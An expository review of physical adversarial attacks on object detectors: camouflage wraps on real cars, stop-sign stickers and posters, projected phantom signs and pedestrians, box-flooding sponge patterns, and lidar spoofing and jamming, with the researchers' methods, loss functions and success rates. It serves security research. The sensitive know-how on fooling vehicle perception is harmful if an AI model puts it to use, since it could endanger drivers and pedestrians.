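For the physical test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, the researchers 3D-printed small scenes, projected their edited photographs onto them, and took pictures with a phone. The detector missed every camouflaged vehicle in both aerial and ground views. However, they had few pictures, and they kept the phone close to the projector to avoid distortion, so the viewpoint hardly changed. The projector also supplied its own light, whereas paint only reflects the light that falls on it. The result shows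 that the pattern still works after being projected and photographed with a phone, but this is a much easier test than flying over a painted car.

### The wrapped Peugeot

Di and colleagues covered a full-sized Peugeot 307 in printed film, in what they believe was the first measured test of full-coverage adversarial camouflage on a real vehicle. Some of the same researchers had designed the pattern in earlier work, against YOLOv3 and for a different car. To fit it to the Peugeot, the team matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, scaled the pattern for each part separately, and blended the seams.

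The pattern also had to be about 24 times larger than the version for a scale model. The researchers used an image-sharpening neural network to fill in the missing detail. The network was built to produce plausible detail, and its design does not ensure that this detail also misleads a detector. The researchers then checked that a printer could reproduce the colours, and chose a matte film to limit reflections.

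The researchers parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn, photographed it while walking around it at two distances, and took more pictures from a roof about two storeys up. This gave 394 daytime photographs, some taken before the car was wrapped and some after. They ran the photographs through six detectors with public COCO weights, at a threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | AP50, normal paint | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, normal paint | Miss rate, wrapped |
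|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80% | 94.06% | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67% | 95.93% | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 99.04% | 97.21% | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 99.50% | 98.43% | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 99.50% | 98.50% | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40% | 92.00% | 13.60% | 10.40% |

YOLOv5, the most affected detector, still found the wrapped car 83% of the time. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the car less often after it was wrapped than before. When the camouflage worked, a detector either reported nothing or labelled the car as something else, such as a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase.

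The pattern should not help a detector, so the drop in misses indicates how much the two sets of photographs differ. The researchers took them about a week apart, because printing and fitting the film took time, and the light and camera positions had changed. If half the photographs show the wrapped car, chance could also easily produce differences of about 3 points in either direction, which covers the results for YOLO11, SSD and Faster R-CNN. YOLOv5's increase of 13 points is too large to attribute to chance.

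It is less clear that YOLOv5's increase came from the adversarial design, because the researchers didn't wrap the car in a plain or random film for comparison. In the thermal trial, random clothing alone raised misses by more than 13 points. The best evidence that the design mattered is that the effect shrinks from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 to YOLO11, as expected if each version has less in common with YOLOv3. However, newer detectors may just be harder to confuse.

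The YOLOv3 surrogate was most likely trained on COCO, like all six targets. An attacker in this position knows as much about the training data as he could hope to, but the wrapped car was still easy to detect.

#### Simulation, scale model and real car

Di and colleagues also report results for three of the detectors in simulation and on a scale model. Each entry gives the miss rate in normal paint, then in camouflage.

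| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% |

The camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 percentage points in simulation and by 13 on the real car. Di and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 60% of the effect. But YOLOv5 missed 29% of the simulated cars even in normal paint, so those pictures were already much harder for it. In the real photograph where the confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.74, the detector still reported the car, but the same fall from 0.35 would have hidden it. The simulated test probably contained many more cars close to the detection threshold, so an equally strong pattern would have hidden more of them.

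The gap between simulation and the real car remains if we count only the cars that a detector found without the camouflage. By that measure, the camouflage reduced YOLOv5's detections by 43% in simulation and by 14% on the real car. For RT-DETR, the figures are 58% and 2.5%.

The simulated pictures may have been hard partly because they were out of distribution, since COCO consists of photographs and a rendered car doesn't look quite like a photographed one. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* describes the same problem with detectors trained on real driving scenes. These detectors did so much worse in the CARLA simulator that the researchers trained them further on 500 simulated samples before testing any camouflage. Without that step, researchers can attribute misses to the camouflage alone when the simulated images are partly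 responsible.

The scale-model results don't fall neatly between those from the other two settings, although Di and colleagues describe a progressive decline. YOLOv5 missed fewer model cars in camouflage than in normal paint, but its precision fell from 97% to 45%, so more than half of the boxes it reported were wrong. The camouflage evidently caused false detections, which the miss rate doesn't count.

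RT-DETR doesn't fit their explanation well either. They suggest that it resisted the real camouflage because transformers rely more on overall shape than on texture. But in simulation, its miss rate rose by 50 points, more than either YOLO model's. A simpler explanation is that the photographs of the real car were easy for it, since it found the car in every one taken before the car was wrapped.

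Di and colleagues also suggest that training on a dataset as large and varied as COCO makes detectors robust. If the detectors had the same weights in all three settings, their training alone can't explain why they did so much worse in simulation. It could be part of the explanation if COCO's variety helps mainly with images that resemble the training photographs.

#### Evening and drone photographs

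Di and colleagues took 200 more photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. The researchers conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its fine detail, so the detector relies on the car's outline, wheels and windows.

That could be right, but they report no evening results for the car in normal paint. Faster R-CNN had missed it in 13.6% of the daytime photographs, so the evening set was probably easier for a reason unrelated to the pattern, such as the distance or the angle.

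They also took 26 photographs from above with a drone. YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and two other detectors a cell phone. The researchers think the camouflage works better from this angle because the photographs show mostly the roof, which the pattern covers completely, and hardly any of the wheels.

They report no miss rate for these photographs and no results for the unwrapped car from above. COCO-trained detectors can also have trouble with steep views of ordinary cars, as YOLOv3 did in Liang and colleagues' simulation. The drone photographs are a good reason to run a proper aerial trial, but 26 pictures without a comparison can't establish how well the camouflage works from the air.

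The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026. No peer-reviewed version or direct replication seems to have followed by early October.

### A wrapped Audi

The closest thing to a second trial gave a much stronger result. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* describes an attack on a type of driving system that merges the views from six cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings, then places three-dimensional boxes on it. The attack, called BEVCA, works on this map instead of the final scores. It compares the map for a scene with the camouflaged car to the map for the same scene without the car, and changes the camouflage texture to reduce the difference around the car's position.

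The researchers used a model called BEVFormer-base to optimise the texture, then printed it and stuck it onto a full-sized Audi. They photographed the car with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. For comparison, they also photographed the car in normal paint and in CNCA, an earlier camouflage designed against ordinary detectors. Each condition had 150 samples. The success rates leave out cars that the model had already missed in normal paint.

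| Target | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (surrogate) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The definition of a miss may explain part of the contrast with the Peugeot. A box counts as a detection only if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%, and these models have to judge distance from camera images. For a car 4.8 metres long, a box 1.6 metres too far forward only just meets that threshold. A slightly worse box would count as a miss, even though a driving system would still register that a car was there.

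The figures for CNCA also suggest that some of the success had little to do with the optimised pattern. In simulation, CNCA lowered BEVFormer-base's average precision only from 0.618 to 0.567, yet on the real car it succeeded 30% of the time. The unusual look of the film, differences between the sets of photographs and the strict overlap rule could all have contributed, and testing a random pattern on the same car would have shown how much. BEVCA's lead of 7 to 22 points over CNCA is a more cautious estimate of the new design's effect.

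The researchers designed the Audi's camouflage against the same type of system they tested it on, which gave it an advantage over the Peugeot's. The surrogate and the targets probably also shared training data, since public versions of these models usually come with weights trained on nuScenes.

### Where the effect goes

Several things can weaken a pattern between the computer and the detector, and some are easier to correct than others.

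Printers mix a few inks and can't produce every colour a screen can show, and those they can produce come out slightly different. To correct for this, Xu and colleagues printed a palette of 960 colours and fitted a formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one. They then optimised the pattern using the predicted printed colours. This works because a given printer shifts colours in much the same way each time. Lighting also changes the colours, and the attacker can't know in advance whether the camera will record the pattern in sunlight, in shade or at dusk.

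Glare does more damage where it occurs. A highlight on glossy film replaces the pattern with white and moves across the bodywork as the camera moves. Matte film reduces glare but doesn't eliminate it.

The fine detail in a pattern is lost as the camera gets farther away. Suppose a camera has a view 60 degrees wide and the detector receives a picture 416 pixels across, the size that Xu and colleagues used. A patch 40 cm wide then covers about 36 pixels at 4 metres, 21 at 7 metres and 7 at 20 metres. At 7 pixels across, only a few large blocks of colour remain. A car is bigger, so its pattern stays visible at greater distances, but only if the pattern consists of large shapes.

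The viewing angle matters mostly because it hides parts of the pattern. A flat patch turned 30 degrees away from the camera loses only 13% of its apparent width, which is unlikely to explain the drop in success that Xu and colleagues measured at that angle. They attribute the drop to part of the pattern going out of view as the wearer turned. Zhang and colleagues' clothes covered the whole body, but most of the defended detectors they tested still detected the wearer better from the side, probably because less of the pattern was visible.

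A pattern also loses some of its effect when it is misplaced. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, shifting the texture on the clothes made the wearer easier to detect, especially if the program hadn't allowed for such shifts. The Peugeot's pattern had been stretched, cut and blended to fit another car. Refitting doesn't necessarily make a pattern ineffective, since Liu and colleagues found that a camouflage designed for an SUV still worked well on a sports car and a minibus.

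Finally, an attacker cannot cover the windows, wheels and headlights of a car that has to remain drivable. Di and colleagues noticed that when a detector mislabelled a car with these parts visible, the wrong label was often a related one, such as "truck" or "bus". Liang and colleagues' simulated car had the same weakness at its tyres. Uncovered parts therefore limit the attack both in simulation and on a real car, and they explain a gap between the two sets of results only if the simulation covers parts that the real wrap leaves bare.

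The Peugeot trial changed nearly all of these conditions at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Researchers could learn more from the existing photographs by digitally adding the intended pattern to the pictures of the unwrapped car. If the detectors missed the digitally patterned car much more often than the wrapped one, the pattern's loss of effectiveness would be mainly due to the printing, the fitting and the way light falls on the film. If they detected both cars equally often, the pattern was already too weak for real photographs of that car, and better printing wouldn't have helped.

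## Experiments that make camera systems detect things that are not there

An attacker may want a detector to raise a false alarm, such as reporting a stop sign on a blank wall or a pedestrian on an empty road. Nguyen and colleagues call this object fabrication. The wrapped Peugeot and the printed T-shirts had the opposite purpose, which was to make detectors miss something. To fabricate an object, the attacker can compute a pattern that raises the detector's score or show the camera a picture of the object. A computed pattern depends on what the detector learned, while a picture depends mostly on what the object looks like.

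### Reversing the objective

To make a detector report a truck where there is none, an attacker only has to raise one candidate box's score above the confidence threshold, whereas hiding a truck requires pushing every box's score below it. The optimisation is the same as for hiding but with the sign reversed, so it changes the pattern to increase the highest "truck" score among the boxes at that place.

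In many detectors, this score is the objectness multiplied by the probability of the class, so both have to be fairly high. An objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.2 give 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.25. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30, so the detector reports a truck.

Poor viewing conditions make a false alarm harder to cause, even though it takes only one box. On a blank wall, blur removes the only features that could have produced a detection. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign benefits from poor conditions, because blur, glare or a steep angle can make the detector lose it.

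### Stop signs made from stickers and posters

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed a sticker that makes YOLOv2 report a stop sign. Their program placed the sticker at random positions in a scene. It first raised the objectness of a box to 0.2, then increased the box's probability of "stop sign". Their copy of YOLOv2 kept any box where the product of these two values was above 0.1, so a box with an objectness of 0.2 needed a stop sign probability of just over 50%.

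Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on an office wall and a cupboard and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Success varied with the size of the sticker, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. They call these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding real signs. The low detection threshold probably helped the attack, since some of the false stop signs might have disappeared at YOLOv2's default of 0.25.

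A few months later, a larger test worked at much greater distances. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, printed a poster 60 cm square to make YOLOv3, trained on COCO, report a stop sign. They minimised

1 − C + β Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

where C is the objectness of the box at the poster's position and pⱼ is the probability the detector gives to class j. The target yⱼ is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class, and β sets the weight of the class part. Take β = 1 and only two classes, "stop sign" and "clock". If the objectness is 0.10 and the class probabilities are 0.05 and 0.60, the loss is 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.36 = 2.16. Once the pattern has brought them to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.02, the loss is 0.10.

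The poster also had to work as a car approached. YOLOv3 searches for large, medium and small objects separately and reports anything that any of these searches finds. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that the search for small objects is the easiest to fool because it relies on few pixels. They therefore optimised the part of the poster that would look small, which was the whole poster from far away and only its centre close up.

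On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 falsely detected a stop sign in the poster in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. From straight ahead, the false detection appeared in over 80% of frames out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the poster worked well up to 15 metres but quickly lost its effect beyond, which the researchers attribute to reflections.

The researchers also drove past the poster while a phone filmed from inside the car. YOLOv3 detected a stop sign in 63% to 81% of the frames, and there was little evidence that the attack was weaker at 30 km/h than at 6 km/h. The detector ran on the recorded video, so the test doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

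When the same team put stickers on a real stop sign to hide it, distance had the opposite effect. The stickers hid the sign in 70% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and in 89% at 20 to 25 metres. We would expect this if losing detail makes it easier to hide an object and harder to cause a false detection.

#### Where stop signs usually stand

Zhao and colleagues noticed that detectors also use an object's surroundings. Their stickers hid a stop sign on a pole from YOLOv3 in 92% of frames indoors but only 53% outdoors. Removing the pole raised the outdoor figure to 77%. They think detectors remember the backgrounds in their training pictures, where stop signs mostly stand on poles beside roads.

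A false stop sign should also be more effective outdoors, where detectors have learned to expect stop signs. The poster designed using YOLOv3 made another detector, R-FCN, report a stop sign in 47% of frames outdoors and 20% indoors. For Mask R-CNN, the rates were 56% and 2%. But the evidence is mixed, because Faster R-CNN reported the false sign about half the time in both places, and the lighting also differed between the indoor and outdoor videos. If the effect is real, an attacker can exploit this pattern in the training data without seeing the data, because everyone knows where stop signs are usually found.

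It was also much easier to make Mask R-CNN detect a false stop sign than miss a real one. Outdoors, the false-sign poster worked on it in 56% of frames, while the hiding stickers designed on YOLOv3 worked in only 9%. The researchers suggest that Mask R-CNN is especially sensitive to stop signs. When a detector readily reports a class, it is hard to hide an object of that class and easy to make the detector report one that isn't there. Alecci and colleagues found a similar pattern for common and rare classes.

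### Projected phantoms

These attacks all need a detector to optimise against and a good deal of computing. *MobilBye* (2019) tested whether an attacker could do without them, using a drone-mounted projector to display ordinary traffic signs in view of a moving car fitted with a commercial driver-assistance system from Mobileye.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to a Tesla Model X and another Mobileye system. They use "phantom" to mean a flat image that a car mistakes for a real object. They projected pictures of pedestrians, cars and road signs or displayed them on a screen.

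In one test on a closed road, the Tesla approached a projected pedestrian at 18 miles per hour and braked to 14. In another, the researchers used a television beside the car's path to play an advertisement that showed a stop sign in one corner for half a second. The Tesla's autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye system, which only warns the driver, gave false notifications about projected signs.

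Nassi and colleagues also varied how long a projected stop sign stayed visible. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than about 0.4 seconds. They report on their project page that a sign lasting an eighth of a second also stopped the car, so shorter signs must sometimes work.

The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but only the cameras could detect a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for anything the camera detects, but this is a guess, since they tested the car without access to its internals. The car tests were demonstrations on 2020 hardware, so they don't show how often phantoms would fool a current model.

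The researchers' test on seven road-sign detectors is better evidence of how widely the method works. Without any optimisation, the projected signs fooled these detectors 81% to 99.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' poster fooled the four detectors it wasn't designed for in 8% to 56% of outdoor frames. The conditions were too different for an exact comparison, and the projected signs may have had an advantage, because the researchers used a road-sign detector to pick the signs out of their footage. Still, a picture of a sign doesn't depend on luck to fool other detectors, because any detector that recognises real signs has learned the features the picture contains.

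The detectors accept the projected picture because their training data contain real objects but no projections labelled as fakes. Mistaking a sign with no depth, or one that shines on a brick wall, for a real sign never raised the loss during training, so the detectors weren't trained to tell them apart. An attacker can assume most training sets have this gap, though a builder can close it by adding such examples.

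#### Later illusions

Researchers have since tried to make phantoms harder for people to notice. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides a sign in a printed advertisement, where a driver-assistance system should read it as a traffic sign but human drivers should overlook it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a test in which a projector casts false lane lines onto the track ahead of a self-driving vehicle. The researchers distinguish this from adversarial noise because the false lines exploit what the model is supposed to do. A model that follows painted lines will tend to follow projected ones, and making it ignore faint lines could also make it ignore worn paint.

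*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic art, which looks distorted except from the right viewpoint, against the cameras of connected cars. It reports an attack success rate above 90% across different weather, lighting and detectors. An overall success rate is hard to compare with the figures for false stop signs unless invented objects are counted separately from missed and mislabelled ones.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a similar attack on face recognition, which uses an optical illusion to show a face in free space. The attacker needs no access to the model or the person being imitated. The paper also argues that, without a defence, sharper sensors are more susceptible to convincing fakes. This is plausible when the fake is a good likeness, because a sharper camera captures more of the features that the fake shares with a real face.

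### Choosing between a pattern and a decoy

The two-feature detector shows why an attacker can build a decoy with so little knowledge of the training data. In that detector, a computed change to the background causes a false alarm only if the change is in roughly the right direction. A perfect replica of the average truck gives both features their average truck values and scores 10, so the attacker can copy a truck instead of estimating a direction from training pictures.

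A plain copy of a stop sign would probably have fooled the detector more reliably than the computed poster. Zhao and colleagues found that YOLOv3 recognises a real stop sign almost as well from the side as from the front, whereas their poster did worse at wide angles. A stop sign is flat, so a good print of one looks much the same to a camera. They didn't compare the poster with a plain copy, which would show what the optimisation achieved.

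An optimised pattern hides the attack from people. A driver who sees a strange poster won't stop for it, and a guard who sees a patterned sticker won't look for a stop sign there. This concealment matters a lot if the aim is to make one car brake while the drivers around it notice nothing. It becomes a weakness if a person checks each detection, because that person can dismiss the sticker at a glance but may be fooled by a good decoy.

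Patterns and decoys also depend differently on the training data. An attacker needs the target detector, or a surrogate that learned similar features, to compute a pattern, and the pattern may fail on a detector with another design. He can build a complete decoy if he knows which objects the detector looks for and what they look like to its sensor. Knowing the training data mainly helps him decide what a cheaper decoy can leave out, such as a truck's wheels and doors if nearly all the training pictures were taken from above.

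### Flooding a detector with boxes

Some attackers may only want the detector to report too many objects, whatever those objects are. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) designed a pattern that slows a detector down by making it find thousands of tiny false objects in a picture. The pattern is digital noise added to every frame of a video, and it works on pictures the detector has not seen before.

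The attack exploits non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes in rounds. Each round compares the most confident remaining box with the others. If no boxes overlap, the algorithm deletes none, and n boxes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. This growth is quadratic because each round has only one box fewer than the last, although the paper calls it factorial.

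The loss has three parts. The first raises the confidence of each candidate box only until it reaches the threshold, because a higher score would add nothing. The second shrinks the boxes to reduce their overlap. The third preserves the detections of real objects to make the attack harder to notice. Shapira and colleagues optimised the pattern on 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others, using a small version of YOLOv5 with a threshold of 0.25.

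| Pattern added to the picture | Boxes entering duplicate removal | Time for that step | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Designed to preserve real detections | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Designed without regard to real detections | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Random noise of the same strength didn't slow the detector. In a test on 15 video clips, the strongest pattern raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 cm between frames at the normal rate and 87 cm at the slower one. The pattern also made the detector miss 82% of the real objects, which is probably the bigger danger.

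The flooding did not transfer to other models, although all the models in the study had learned from COCO. A pattern made on YOLOv5 left only 10 boxes for duplicate removal in YOLOv3 and 5 in YOLOv4, and these detectors found just 10% and 5% of the original objects. The pattern was designed to create thousands of false alarms but caused misses instead, perhaps because such strong noise obscures the picture. An attacker who had the right training data but used the wrong model would have hidden real objects rather than added false ones.

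A pattern made using all three models caused each of them to produce 11,800 to 14,500 boxes. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses. The result supports this only if the target's model is one of those the attacker used to make the pattern, because the pattern wasn't tested on any other detector.

When the researchers allowed any class, the program produced mainly false people and chairs. They suspect this is because "person" is the most common class in the training data, COCO, and "chair" the third most common. If they are right, an attacker can create false detections of common objects more easily than of rare ones, but the researchers didn't test this by retraining a detector with different class proportions.

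The attack has been demonstrated only in software. It overloads non-maximum suppression, a step that some detectors, such as the transformer designs, don't have, although they can still report false objects. In other detectors, the builder could limit how many boxes enter the step. Shapira and colleagues point out that the limit might discard real objects along with the false ones, and then the attack would cause missed detections even without slowing the detector.

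### How decoys cause misses

A few dozen good decoys can force the same trade-off on anyone who has to check a detector's reports. Suppose a detector searches aerial photographs containing 10 real targets, 50 decoys and 9,990 other objects. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 3 for both targets and decoys and 0 for the other objects.

With a threshold of 2.33, the detector reports 75% of the targets and 1% of the background objects. Raising the threshold to 3.09 cuts these shares to 46% and 0.1%.

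| Expected reports | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Decoys | 37.5 | 23 |
| Background objects | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 145 | 38 |
| Precision | 5% | 12% |

The higher threshold removes most of the background but also loses three of the real targets. This might be worthwhile without decoys, since precision would rise from 7% to 32%, but with decoys 33 of the 38 reports are still wrong.

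Raising the threshold further can't solve the problem. If p is the share of targets that pass the threshold and q is the share of background objects, the expected precision is

10p / (10p + 50p + 9,990q)

The decoys have the same p as the targets because their scores follow the same curve. Even if q were zero, precision would be 10/60, or one in six. A single search could do better by luck, but no threshold would do better on average. At a threshold of 4, precision would be 83% without decoys and 16% with them, and the detector would report an average of only 1.6 of the 10 targets.

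The decoys also cause misses when the number of people checking the reports is fixed. Suppose these people have time for 38 reports. Without decoys, they could lower the threshold to about 2.73 and have 6 real targets among the 38. With decoys, they have to keep the threshold at 3.09, where the detector finds 4.6. The decoys therefore cause about 1.4 more real targets to be missed, even though the targets' appearance hasn't changed.

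This depends on the decoys being as convincing as real targets. If the decoys' scores had a mean of 2 instead of 3, raising the threshold would remove decoys faster than targets. Precision would rise from 21% at a threshold of 3.09 to 52% at 4, but at the higher threshold the detector would miss more than eight of the ten real targets.

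## Experiments with lidar, radar, radio and sonar signals

A decoy for a camera has to look like the real object. Lidar, radar and active sonar send out pulses or waves and measure what comes back, so an attacker can also send a false echo to the sensor. Radio receivers and passive sonar only receive signals, but an attacker can transmit to them too. In each case the detector works from a processed record of the signals.

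| Sensor | What the detector receives | How an outsider can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | a point cloud, which lists the position and brightness of each spot that returned light | send light that registers as an echo, or drown out the real echoes |
| Driving radar | a map of echo strength by distance, speed and direction | the same, with radio waves |
| Imaging radar | a picture of the ground built from radar echoes | add reflecting objects, or transmit false echoes |
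| Radio receiver | a waveform, the strength and phase of the signal over time | imitate a transmitter, or add a small signal to a real one |
| Sonar | a picture of the seabed, or a spectrogram showing which pitches are present at each moment | add sound, or change what reflects it |

Attacks on systems that use lidar, radar, radio or sonar can deceive the sensor, exploit what the model learned, or do both. A lidar measures the time t between a laser pulse and its echo and computes the distance as ct/2, where c is the speed of light. If a false pulse arrives 40 billionths of a second after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 6 metres away. Every program that uses the point cloud then receives that false point. Whether a detector reports 60 such points as a car depends on its training.

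An attack deceives the sensor rather than the detector if it would still work after another program, written by hand or trained on other data, replaced the detector. In that case, knowing the training data doesn't help the attacker.

### False cars made of a few points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect a nonexistent obstacle about 5 metres ahead (*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). With a laser, they could reliably add about 60 points to a lidar's point cloud, whereas a real car at that distance returns about 2,000.

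The researchers first added lidar points without using any knowledge of the detector. They replayed recorded patterns, placed them at 100 different angles and tried 100 random shapes, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. They then used full access to the network to move and rescale the points to raise its score. Following the gradient worked only 30% of the time, because the search often stopped at a position where no small change helped. Starting from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75%. This attack required the network's weights but not its training data.

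The researchers used a real laser and a real lidar, but they ran the experiment indoors and used software to add the false points to recordings of Californian streets. They did not test the laser on a moving car.

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 of these patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none fooled two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. Sun and colleagues had trained those two on KITTI, a public collection of street recordings, while Apollo's public model came already trained with its own labels. Both the architecture and the training data probably differed, so the test can't show which difference stopped the patterns from transferring.

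#### Half-hidden and distant cars

Sun and colleagues also investigated why 60 points could be enough. A car five times as far away fills a twenty-fifth of the area in the lidar's view, so it returns about 80 points instead of 2,000. A car mostly hidden behind another one also returns few points. A detector trained on street scenes therefore has to learn that a small cluster can be a car, but it doesn't necessarily learn that this is true only when the car is far away or something is in front of it.

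To test this, the researchers took the points of 100 half-hidden cars and 100 distant ones and moved them to an empty spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. All three detectors reported every one of these impossible cars, and nearly all the confidence scores changed by less than 10%.

One lidar attack needs no access to the model. The researchers copied small clusters of lidar points from half-hidden cars in KITTI, and made others by simulating a lidar's view of a 3D car model. With more than 60 points, the false cars fooled each detector over 80% of the time. The simulated clusters did about as well as those from KITTI, even though two of the detectors were trained on KITTI. An attacker with data matching the training set thus had little or no advantage over one with a 3D model of a car.

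The weakness still comes from training. As training made PointPillars and PointRCNN more accurate, the attack on them worked more often. But nearly any collection of street recordings contains distant and half-hidden cars, so an attacker can guess that the weakness exists without seeing the data. Sun and colleagues added most of their false cars digitally and ran only preliminary trials with a real laser.

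### Making real objects disappear

Removing an object's points can require even less knowledge of the detector. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) exploited two ordinary features of lidar systems: many sensors keep only the strongest echo from each direction, and the software discards points that are implausibly close to the sensor. A strong false echo that appears to come from very nearby therefore replaces the real one and is then discarded, so the detector receives no point from that direction.

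The attacker has to know how the sensor and its software work, which he can learn from manuals or by buying the same lidar. He doesn't need the detector's weights or training data. The researchers transmitted real laser signals, removed a pedestrian from a point cloud outdoors and tested the attack on a moving robot and a car. With the vehicle at 5 km/h, they removed 90% of the target's points in 92.7% of attempts. The crashes they report happened in a driving simulator.

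Removing 90% of the points doesn't always hide the object. A nearby car would still have about 200 of its 2,000 points, more than Sun and colleagues needed to fake a car. When some points remain, detection again depends on what the detector learned about sparse clusters.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a cruder method that doesn't require the attacker to follow the sensor's timing. It floods the receiver with pulses, so the lidar records false distances instead of the real echoes. In a test with real lasers and vehicles, five cars in front of the lidar went undetected for more than 10 seconds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise, from which no program could recover the original scene. A better-trained detector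 would not help much, because the information is lost before the data reach it.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference instead of light. It reports that interfering with a lidar's electronics can add points, remove them or switch the sensor off. The researchers tested removal in the real world and also tried to hide an object from a moving lidar. The attack targets the hardware, but they also measured how the disturbed point clouds affected five learned detectors.

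*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) aims to achieve the effect of a full removal with far less interference. It first estimates which parts of an object matter most to the detector, then disturbs only those directions. Which parts matter depends on what the detector learned, so here a surrogate trained on similar data could help the attacker.

### Newer sensors and different training sets

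Nearly all the early experiments used the same older lidar. Sato and colleagues fired lasers at nine lidar models, including newer ones that vary the timing of their pulses. Manufacturers added this feature mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also stops an attacker from predicting where a false point will appear. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres.

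On the older sensor, the researchers could place more than 6,000 points and draw a complete car or person. A real car returns fewer points than that, so the attacker no longer has to rely on the detector accepting sparse clusters. But of the seven sensors compared, only this one allowed such precise drawing.

To find out how the measured sensor errors affect detection, Sato and colleagues simulated them and ran several detectors on the resulting point clouds. They also tested versions of one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five different data sets. They used the same attack and the same KITTI test scenes for all five.

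| Training data | False car reported, predictable timing | False car reported, varied timing (average of five sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Private data from Apollo | 88% | 10% |

This is one of the few experiments on any sensor that keep the detector's design fixed and change its training data. With varied timing, the same signal almost always succeeded against two versions of the detector but rarely against two others.

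Part of the difference may arise because the researchers counted as a success any reported box that overlapped the false car's position, however slightly. The version trained on KITTI reported the false car 2% of the time when its points were typically 1.5 metres out of place, but 60% of the time when they could be up to 191 metres out. Points scattered that widely could not keep the shape of a car, so those successes must have another cause, perhaps boxes that the detector tends to report near that spot anyway.

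For attacks that removed points, the order of the data sets was roughly reversed. Detectors trained on Lyft and nuScenes, which were the most prone to detecting false cars, were the hardest to stop from detecting real ones. They could still detect a car after the researchers had randomly deleted all but 10 of its points. Sato and colleagues suggest that the choice of data set changes a detector's balance between misses and false alarms, much as lowering its confidence threshold would.

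An attacker who knew the training set could use this result to predict whether adding or removing an object was more likely to work. He would still send the same signal, because none of these attacks was designed from the training data. The experiment measures how the builder's choice of data changes a detector's weaknesses, not what an attacker gains by having that data.

#### Sensors that mark their pulses

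One newer lidar sends its pulses in a pattern and ignores most light that doesn't match. An attacker's light can still match by chance often enough to affect about 100 points. In Sato and colleagues' simulations, limiting the attacker to 100 points reduced the success of attacks that add false cars by only 3% on average, but reduced the success of attacks that hide real cars by 63%. This is because 100 false points can be enough to make a detector report a car, but a real car that loses 100 of its 2,000 points is still easy to detect.

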